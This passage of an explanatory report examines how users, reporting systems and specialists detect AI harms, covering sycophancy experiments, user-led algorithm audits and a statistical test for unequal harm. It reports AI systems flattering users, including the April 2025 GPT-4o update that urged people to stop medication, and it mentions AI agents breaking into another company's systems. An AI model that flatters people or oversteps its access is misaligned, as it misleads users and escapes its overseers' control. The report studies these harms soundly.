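Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from the same conversations that users rated, so it may reflect a change in who gives feedback, or users' growing willingness to discuss personal problems, rather than a change in the AI.

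### Misjudgement without flattery

People also misjudge how AI affects their work when the effect can be measured objectively and there is little reason for flattery. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

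METR's later data suggest that AI sped developers up instead. In February 2026 it reported that AI had cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers who returned from the first experiment and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error included no change. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks for which they especially wanted to use it. This probably made AI look less useful than it was.

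The finding that AI slowed developers down is therefore out of date. It is still good evidence of how well people judge AI's effect on their own work, although only 16 developers took part. A developer who says AI makes her faster is more likely to be right now than in early 2025, but the developers in the first experiment wrongly said the same thing.

Users can underrate AI as well as overrate it. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment did not notice that AI had improved their stories. Subtracting a fixed amount from users' ratings to allow for enthusiasm would therefore not correct them.

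### Why more ratings do not solve the problem

Averaging users' ratings reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors most of them share. If one user rates a reply too generously and another too harshly, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings.

In the live chats in the sycophancy experiments, participants rated the flattering AI 0.46 points higher for quality than the critical one, with a margin of error from 0.27 to 0.66. With 80,000 participants instead of 800, and the same average, the margin would narrow to between about 0.44 and 0.48. The company running the chatbot would then be much surer that people preferred the flattering version, but it would know no more about whether they had treated their friends fairly.

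Such ratings also matter because companies use human feedback to train models. They commonly build a preference model, which predicts the replies that people would like, and reward the chatbot for producing them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and looked at which ones the preference model favoured. Choosing the favoured replies did not change the share of disempowering answers much. That is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but the preference model still did not reliably filter such answers out. The test was limited, because the prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

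Asking users for a rating a week later could catch some harms that an immediate rating misses, since users who sent a message and regretted it gave low ratings. Sharma and colleagues propose that AI assistants check in with users periodically and that training take account of how users fare in the long term. A company could also ask what happened, such as whether the user and her friend made up, instead of whether the advice was good. Neither change would catch the harm to a user who still believes a delusion.

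Adding up users' ratings would not measure societal harm even if users judged AI's effects on themselves perfectly. No writer's rating of her own story, for example, would reflect the loss of variety across all writers' stories. Users can also misjudge the effects they experience directly, so the totals can mislead about those too.

### Users who notice

Some people do detect flattery, as the public backlash against a 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how they do it. The study analysed discussions of sycophancy among 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community for ChatGPT users, covering the second half of 2025.

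The simplest clue was the praise itself, such as a reply that called an ordinary question "Beautiful". Other users tested ChatGPT deliberately, such as a start-up founder who proposed business ideas with weak logic and found that it supported them anyway. Some compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, which had criticised work that ChatGPT praised. Others noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they framed a question differently, and some pretended to be someone else to see whether its verdict changed.

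Some of these methods resemble what researchers do. To test whether a model was flattering people, Jiang and colleagues also asked the same question from different positions, but they collected 30 replies to each version. Their results show why comparison is useful. They trained programs to recognise a sycophantic reply without seeing the question or any other reply. Given one sycophantic reply and one sound one, the best program identified the sycophantic one about 70% of the time on average, where guessing would achieve 50%. On replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, every program did little better than chance. The researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed some obvious clues, so flattery in real conversations may be easier to spot. Even so, a user who reads only one answer has little evidence for judging whether it is fair.

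Noshin and colleagues describe users who noticed flattery and also worked around it by telling the chatbot to adopt a particular persona or giving it firmer instructions.

None of this shows how common such vigilance is. Jiang and colleagues cite the Reddit research as evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, but a search for people who discuss sycophancy cannot show what share of users notice it. The participants who called a flattering AI "objective" are better evidence that many people miss it, since the researchers had not selected them for their interest in the subject.

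Users also notice some kinds of flattery more easily than others. A founder who deliberately gives an AI a bad idea already knows the right answer, but someone who asks whether she was unfair to her sister usually doesn't. Exaggerated praise for a question is obvious and irritating, while a calm reply that leaves out the sister's side may seem balanced.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

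People who like flattering replies may not be making a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They did not choose it for the quality of its advice. If a user wants comfort after a bad day and gets it, an evaluator who records a harm is applying the evaluator's idea of a good conversation instead of the user's.

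Noshin and colleagues strengthen this objection. Some users in their sample were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation and actively sought affirmation from AI, and the researchers argue that eliminating sycophancy altogether may be misguided. Sharma and colleagues share part of the worry. They say that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself, and that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even with good intentions. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

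Their definition of harm answers part of the objection because it measures people's actions, such as sending messages they later regretted, against those people's own values rather than a researcher's ideals. The objection applies more to Cheng and colleagues, who relied on Reddit users' verdicts about who was in the wrong. They obtained similar results when they checked this standard against the views of paid online participants, but that still measures people against other people's opinions.

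How much a person's choice deserves respect also depends on what she thought she was choosing. Cody Turner, an ethicist whom Parshall quotes in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, argues that sycophancy deprives people of truth. That complaint is serious when someone asked for an honest opinion and believes she received one, but less so when she knowingly asked for encouragement. The chatbots in the choice experiment carried no labels, so the 54.6% shows which conversation people enjoyed. Some might have chosen differently had they known how each AI worked.

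People's preferences can also conflict. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked some participants what they wanted from a close friend or relative when seeking advice on a personal problem, and asked others what they wanted from an AI. The first group rated emotional support and reassurance about their strengths as much more important than the second group did. Yet the sycophantic AI attracted people largely by making them feel understood. Anyone who appeals to users' preferences has to explain why the choice users made after a short conversation should outweigh what they said they wanted from AI.

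However, measuring a harm does not limit users' choices. A company could tell them that one style of reply tends to make people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, and still let them choose it. The charge of paternalism applies more directly to a company or regulator that removes the option, and only to the extent that the harm falls on the user alone. In the experiments on conflict, users' reluctance to apologise also affected the other person in the conflict, who did not rate the chatbot.

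## What can users find together that specialists miss?

Users who compare their experiences can get some of the evidence that each lacks alone. They also use AI systems in more ways than any team of testers can foresee, so together they find faults that nobody had thought to look for. One product team spent months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. Once the software was in use, people complained that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

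A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" in messages to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester would have needed to read Persian to spot the error, and even then would have had little reason to try one country after another. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to show that testers need both technical skill and knowledge of which mistakes matter to which people, which often comes from experience.

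### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues define everyday algorithm auditing as the ways people detect, investigate and make sense of an algorithm's harmful behaviour while using it normally. This is a loose sense of "audit", since nobody sets a standard or appoints an auditor. Typically someone stumbles on a problem and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. Sometimes the company then makes a change. The researchers collected 15 cases and studied four in depth: two complaints about how Twitter cropped pictures, one about the review site Yelp and one about the hotel site Booking.com.

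How much proof users need depends on the fault. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", one example was enough, no matter how often the same thing happened to white people. Other complaints require a comparison. Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her name on Google and saw an advertisement that linked it with an arrest record. To find out whether this was discrimination, she had to search for many names associated with Black people and compare the results with those for other names.

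Users with good evidence did not always get attention. From about 2011, small business owners suspected that Yelp hid favourable reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forums, and nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but nobody proved the bias and the suits failed. Guests on Booking.com had a much stronger case. People who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site turned their answers into a score of 2.5 out of 10, and anyone could confirm this by filling in the form. Hardly anyone noticed, although Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp complaint spread further because the owners' livelihoods were at stake and they had somewhere to talk to each other.

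The 15 cases show that users can find serious faults, but not how often they find them or how often they are wrong. The researchers started with well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so complaints that led to nothing were unlikely to be included. Some of the "everyday users", such as Sweeney and Buolamwini, were also experts. Buolamwini, a researcher, discovered that facial analysis software did not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. She and Sweeney both went on to run formal studies. They had the training to measure a bias, but they first noticed it because it affected them.

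### Two complaints that specialists checked

The best-known of the four cases began in September 2020, when a researcher called Madland posted on Twitter a picture of a video call between him and a Black colleague. Twitter's automatic preview cropped the colleague out, and it still showed only Madland after he swapped the two sides of the picture. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, since Obama's was blue, but the preview still showed McConnell after the ties were swapped.

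These were sensible experiments, but a few striking pictures cannot establish a general pattern, as one user pointed out at the time. Another user ran 92 comparisons, which still left a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Three Twitter employees then ran a larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) randomly paired photographs of celebrities and recorded which face the algorithm chose. They made 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups, which cut the margin to about 1 point.

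The algorithm did favour white people over Black people, but only slightly. It favoured women over men more strongly, although the public argument was mainly about race. In the most lopsided comparison the researchers describe, it chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time. The cause may have been contrast, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. When the algorithm scored each photograph separately, its preference for white men over Black men reversed. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity.

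The researchers did not confirm another complaint, that the algorithm cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. In samples of 100 pictures of each sex, at most three crops missed the head, usually because they were centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers still recommended that Twitter stop this kind of automatic cropping. People had also objected that they could not choose how a picture of themselves would appear, and treating groups equally would not have solved that problem.

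The complaint about the Apple Card was less successful. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that something similar had happened to him and his wife. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days.

The state's financial regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, then investigated. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), officials interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records, and analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They used regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women while holding other differences constant. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics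 had similar outcomes, and they found no unlawful discrimination, deliberate or not.

Unlike the job applicant, these couples could compare their terms, but the comparison misled them. They assumed that people who share their finances should receive the same terms, whereas lenders look at each person's credit history. Often only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one. The bank could explain its decision in every case that the regulator raised.

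But the complainants had found real problems. Customer service staff could not tell them why their limits differed, and the bank made new customers wait six months before they could appeal. The New York State Department of Financial Services criticised both failings, and the bank dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints. The department's finding also did not establish that the card treats women fairly overall, because comparing women and men with equivalent credit histories cannot detect inequality in the histories themselves. The department noted that women and minorities still generally qualify for less credit at a higher cost.

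In both cases, users noticed something that deserved investigation, but their explanations were partly or wholly wrong. This is a reason to take complaints seriously as leads and have someone else measure the harm before anyone acts on the users' explanations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users have also exposed a fault that OpenAI's own tests missed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a candid account of how this happened.

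Users' own ratings were part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models to write replies that score well on several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

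Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users, a method called an A/B test. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

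Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Managers had to choose between this vague unease and the favourable numbers, and they released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

Complaints soon spread online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed that the Earth is flat. Some people had come across the problem by accident, and others had tested how absurd an idea the chatbot would praise. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

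It is uncertain how much credit the public deserves. OpenAI monitored its own data as well as user feedback that weekend. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Users' complaints at least drew attention to a behaviour that no formal test had covered.

Users helped to expose a fault they had also helped to cause, once they could see more than their own chats. A thumbs up records one person's reaction to one reply, and a flattering reply is pleasant to receive. On social media, people saw the chatbot give the same praise to thousands of others, including some with terrible ideas. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the chatbot with the one they had used the week before.

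Slower harms got less attention. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues report that magazines covered these stories, but they led to no response as decisive as the withdrawal of the update. They put this down partly to the difficulty of the problem, but also suspect that Twitter's likes and reposts showed how many people agreed about the flattery, while the Reddit stories still looked like separate tragedies.

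### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a way to catch problems that would never go viral. Under aggregated individual reporting, an organisation collects reports from people affected by one AI system, analyses them together as they arrive, and decides in advance what pattern would make it act. Reports could also come from people who don't use the system themselves, such as patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taker or the family of someone who talks to a chatbot.

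The model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. It works as follows:

1. A patient who falls ill after a vaccination can file a report that names the vaccine and the illness and gives details such as age and sex. Manufacturers and health professionals must report certain cases.
2. The agencies compare how often each illness appears in the reports on a vaccine with how often they would expect it to appear.
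3. If an illness is unusually common, they investigate further and may warn doctors and the public.

A single report proves very little, because some people will fall ill shortly after a vaccination by coincidence. The agencies look for an excess of reports and do not have to decide whether each one is right.

Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. This may help the person who complained, but the bureau does not focus on what the complaints have in common. Academics have found worrying trends in the data, yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from the database.

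A few projects have tried something similar with algorithms. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a program that let them report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. One hospital system has gathered doctors' comments on an AI tool that writes up their consultations. By grouping similar comments, researchers found types of error that could endanger patients.

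### A test for unequal harm

The number of reports from each group can reveal that a system harms some groups more than others, if the analyst allows for differences in how readily people complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*.

Their rule flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, meaning everyone who has dealt with the system. With β set at 1.75, the rule would flag a group that makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants if it sent in more than 35% of the reports.

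A group can be over-represented because the system harms its members more often, or because they send in more reports for each harm. The two effects multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for the whole population. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per real harm, divided by the average number. If the left-hand side is at least β, and relative reporting is at most b, then:

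relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, which means the group sends at most 25% more reports per harm than average. The relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant.

An example with invented figures shows why this works. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 2,000 of them belong to the group, and the bank wrongly refuses 500 of the 10,000. It receives 100 reports, or 0.2 per wrongful refusal, and 35 of them come from the group. If the group sends in at most 0.25 reports per wrongful refusal, the bank must have wrongly refused at least 140 of its members. That is at least 7% of the group, compared with 5% of all applicants.

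The conclusion depends on b. If the group might send in 75% more reports per harm than average, b is 1.75 and the bound falls to 1, so the group may be no worse off than average. In the invented bank, 100 wrongful refusals at 0.35 reports each would also produce 35 reports, and 100 refusals out of 2,000 is the average rate of 5%. If b is 2, the bound is 0.875, so the group could be better off than average. Because b can't be worked out from the reports alone, someone has to estimate it from other evidence, such as a survey that asks people whether they were harmed and whether they reported it.

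There is also a risk of false alarms. An analyst who checks the figures after every report will sooner or later see a chance excess in some group, so the threshold has to allow for repeated checks of many groups. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues tested works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that the group's share of reports exceeds the limit. After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

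1 + λ × (x − β × share of population)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the group's true share is within the limit, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is strong evidence that the share exceeds the limit. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 115 groups to at most 10%, the analyst flags a group when its gambler reaches 1,150 dollars.

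#### How many reports it takes

Dai and colleagues first applied their methods to real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that the risk is concentrated in young men. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and went through the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. They would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the method and on β, which they varied from 2 to 3. The betting method needed 61 to 80 reports and would have flagged this group between 23 March and 5 April. Flagging boys aged 12 to 17 took longer, partly because the vaccine was not authorised for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

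This is an impressive result, but patients did not achieve it alone, because some of the reports came from health professionals and manufacturers. The researchers also looked only at myocarditis, which doctors had already singled out in published case studies, so the reports showed who was at risk once specialists knew which illness to look for.

The mortgage example is closer to the problem of biased AI. The news outlet The Markup had found large racial disparities in American mortgage decisions from 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used about 183,000 applications that three large lenders had refused, and counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. No reporting system existed, so they simulated three versions of one. In the first, applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report. In the second,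 everyone reported. In the third, applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to report, so most reports did not reflect a real harm.

The table shows the average number of reports the betting method needed before it flagged the first of 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

| β | Healthiest finances report most | Everyone reports | Weakest finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
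| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Across all three methods the range was much wider, from 60 reports to about 29,750. With β at 1.8 and the most informative reports, the most cautious method flagged no group within 40,000 reports in any of 100 trials. The groups that the betting method flagged were worse off, with an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98. Misleading reports led to earlier flags, but usually of a group that had suffered somewhat less harm.

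These numbers look achievable for a large lender. If 1% of the 183,000 refused applicants had reported, in the same proportions as in the simulation, there would have been about 1,830 reports. That would be enough for the betting method when β is 1.2 or 1.4, but far too few when β is 1.8.

The simulation also shows that b is hard to choose. When everyone reported, one group sent 2.3 times the average number of reports per real harm. When people with weak finances reported most, the highest rate was 2.7 times the average. An analyst who had assumed a maximum of 1.25 would have been wrong, even though the flagged groups were in fact worse off.

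### What pooled reports miss

The faults that reach the public through social media tend to be funny, shocking or common. A chatbot's praise for a ridiculous business plan makes a better post than an error that affects a few people with a rare medical condition. A formal reporting system reduces this bias because dull reports count as much as entertaining ones. But it may attract organised campaigns, like those in which crowds post bad reviews of a film or game to punish its makers.

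A formal system also receives reports only from people who know it exists and have time to use it. If members of a harmed group rarely report, the group may never be flagged, so the absence of a flag does not show that an AI system is fair. When two groups are harmed equally, the methods that Dai and colleagues tested flag the larger one first, because its reports accumulate faster.

People cannot report harms they do not notice, so women who never saw Facebook's advertisement for mechanics would have had nothing to report. Even complete reporting would not expose the hiring tool described earlier, which rejects 91% of one group and 88% of the other. If the groups are the same size, the worse-off group's risk of rejection is less than 1.02 times the average, which is too small a difference for the test to detect. Because the test compares groups with each other, it would also miss a fault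 like GPT-4o's flattery if it affected everyone equally. To catch that, an analyst would need to compare the number of complaints about the new version with the number about the previous one.

Somebody also has to run and fund the system. A developer has the most information and can fix a fault immediately, as OpenAI did, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside organisation has less reason to hide them but cannot change the product. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's findings but never disclosed whether they led it to change its recommendations.

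Outside projects often run out of money too. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a once-praised browser extension that no longer exists. FairFare, which collects data from ride-hailing drivers to check whether they are underpaid, has done better, helping drivers to organise and influencing legislation.

### Where people can report in late 2026

Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. The best-known public collections have a different purpose. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026, but most entries are news stories about many different systems. Number 1,697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a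 similar monitor for policymakers, which gathers news from around the world. These collections are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they can't show whether one bank's algorithm harms one group more than another, because they don't collect ordinary people's experiences of that algorithm.

Governments have begun to build reporting channels, but mostly for people inside the industry. New York opened a portal for large AI developers on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January, and the state's public records law will not cover the reports. The law covers events such as deaths, injuries and the theft of a model, so a biased mortgage algorithm would not qualify. The state's attorney general has a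 separate confidential portal, and *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) describes it as a channel for AI workers. At the federal level, a White House task force is designing a process for AI laboratories to report incidents to officials (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

Reporting channels that rely on developers can miss even serious incidents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

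Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that covers more than the leading developers. They are mainly worried about AI agents and about models that anyone can download and run, where there may be no developer watching. The same gap exists for slower, less dramatic harms, since a developer can report only what it has noticed and has no duty to ask the people affected.

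## What do specialist evaluators measure, and what do they leave out?

Specialists can look for harms that nobody has reported. They can ask a model thousands of questions, run experiments on people who use it, or compare records that no single person has seen. Most have tested models without users, although a societal harm depends on what happens once people use a model.

### A bias hidden in hospital records

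American hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It gave every patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3% qualified automatically. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. At the threshold for automatic help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that if the program had ranked equally sick people equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically instead of 17.7%.

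Patients were unlikely to complain about a nurse they were never offered. A doctor who thought one patient's score was too low could not have told from that case that Black patients' scores were too low more often.

The program did not take race into account. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year and used that as a measure of need. Sicker patients' care generally costs more, but Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers such as poverty, distrust of doctors and doctors' own attitudes. So although the program predicted cost accurately, it underestimated Black patients' needs.

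Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders without a program's data and objective can document a disparity but only guess at its cause. The researchers had both, so they could test their explanation by training new versions of the program that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked highest-risk when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

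Specialists had already evaluated the original program and missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had compared it with nine other widely used programs of its kind by how accurately they predicted cost. The program also looked fair by that standard, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

The program's maker later repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company made the program predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The company cooperated only after the researchers had finished their analysis. The discovery depended on records from a hospital that had deployed the program.

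### Testing the model alone

Researchers evaluate generative AI at three levels: the model alone, people interacting with it, and the wider society. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) illustrates these levels with misinformation. A tester can check a model's answers for factual errors without involving anyone else. To find out whether people believe the errors, researchers need to run experiments with people, and to find out how far the errors spread, they need to study the systems that pass them on.

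Evaluators have concentrated on the first level. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. Fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with AI, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context. These figures are three years old and cover only publications in English. Experiments with people have since become more common, but they are slower and more expensive than running a model through a list of questions.

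Such a list, with a rule for scoring the answers, is called a benchmark. It lets anyone compare many models on the same questions. It can show that a model has a potentially harmful tendency, such as associating nursing with women, but not how much harm results. That depends on who uses the model, for what, and whether anyone checks its output, so the same tendency might distort thousands of hiring decisions or none.

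Benchmarks also tend to be narrower than their names suggest. Of the 95 evaluations of toxic or unfair portrayals that Rauh and colleagues found, 23% measured bias by whether a model associates certain occupations with men or women. This focus comes partly from Winogender and WinoBias, two benchmarks that researchers designed for the specific problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of bias and built similar tests for images. A model can do well on all these tests and still show bias against people because of their age, religion or disability.

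In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. One success proves that the behaviour is possible but not that it is common. The method also suits some harms better than others. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tests that involve people or several rounds of conversation often assume a malicious user. OpenAI's safety tests had a similar emphasis and missed GPT-4o's flattery. According to the same paper, tests of single replies miss harms that build up over months, such as a student's growing dependence on an AI companion.

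The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, describes several problems with longer tests. Evaluators often simulate the user with another AI or with a fixed script that stays the same whatever the model replies. They use an AI to grade thousands of conversations, and AI graders tend to favour models from their own family. Most tests also send questions directly to a model, whereas the public uses a product to which the company has added its own instructions and design. Some of the products that people worry about most, such as the companion service Character.AI, do not give researchers direct access to their models.

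### Experiments with people

A randomized experiment can show that AI causes an effect because, on average, the groups differ only in the AI they use. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, has run several of the largest. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, one of its researchers calls such trials the "gold standard" and says the team has studied almost 100,000 participants.

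One of the longest trials tested AI that behaves like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of the model Llama 3.1 to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

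People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. They never rated the warmer versions as noticeably more helpful. People who had used them were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings companies commonly use to train AI overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

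This is strong evidence about individuals, but a trial that randomises individuals can miss societal harm. Suppose that people with AI companions see less of their friends, and the friends become lonelier too. Those friends are either outside the trial or scattered across its groups, so comparing the groups does not capture their loss. To measure it, researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns to different conditions, which is expensive and leaves few schools or towns to compare. Some societal effects are easier to study. Doshi and Hauser measured the loss of variety in stories by comparing whole collections written with and without AI.

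Findings can also depend on which outcome evaluators measure. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The full title of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) states that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", meaning choices with something real at stake. The two results are compatible because the studies concern different decisions, but estimates of AI's influence on society based on self-reports alone might well be too high.

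### From experiments to elections

Political persuasion is a good test of how well evaluators can connect the levels, because a model's ability to persuade is easy to mistake for an effect on an election. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that larger models changed people's political attitudes more, and that training a model specifically to persuade increased its influence further. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The main study involved more than 76,000 people and 19 models.

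The AI Security Institute notes that persuasion worked best in long discussions packed with information, which people might not choose to have outside an experiment. Its researchers therefore also studied ordinary use. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, then compared chatbots with self-directed internet search in randomised trials. Both increased belief in accurate statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount.

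Together, the survey and the trials give a rough estimate of the effect on the whole electorate. If using chatbots instead of search engines had left 13% of voters 2 points more misinformed on a 100-point scale, the average misinformation score across all voters would have risen by 0.26 points. The trials suggest that the real difference between chatbots and search engines was close to zero. This is about as close as recent research comes to measuring a societal harm.

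The estimate covers only direct effects on people who used chatbots to look things up. It leaves out voters who saw AI-generated propaganda elsewhere and any damage to newspapers that lost readers to chatbots. It also applies only to the models of the time. The institute acknowledges that other studies have found that AI does increase belief in misinformation.

### Logs, surveys and natural experiments

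Usage logs record what people typed, and they are numerous enough to reveal rare problems, as in the study of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations. But they seldom show what users did after a conversation, and they contain nothing from people who never used the system. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which researchers analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and also surveyed the users over time.

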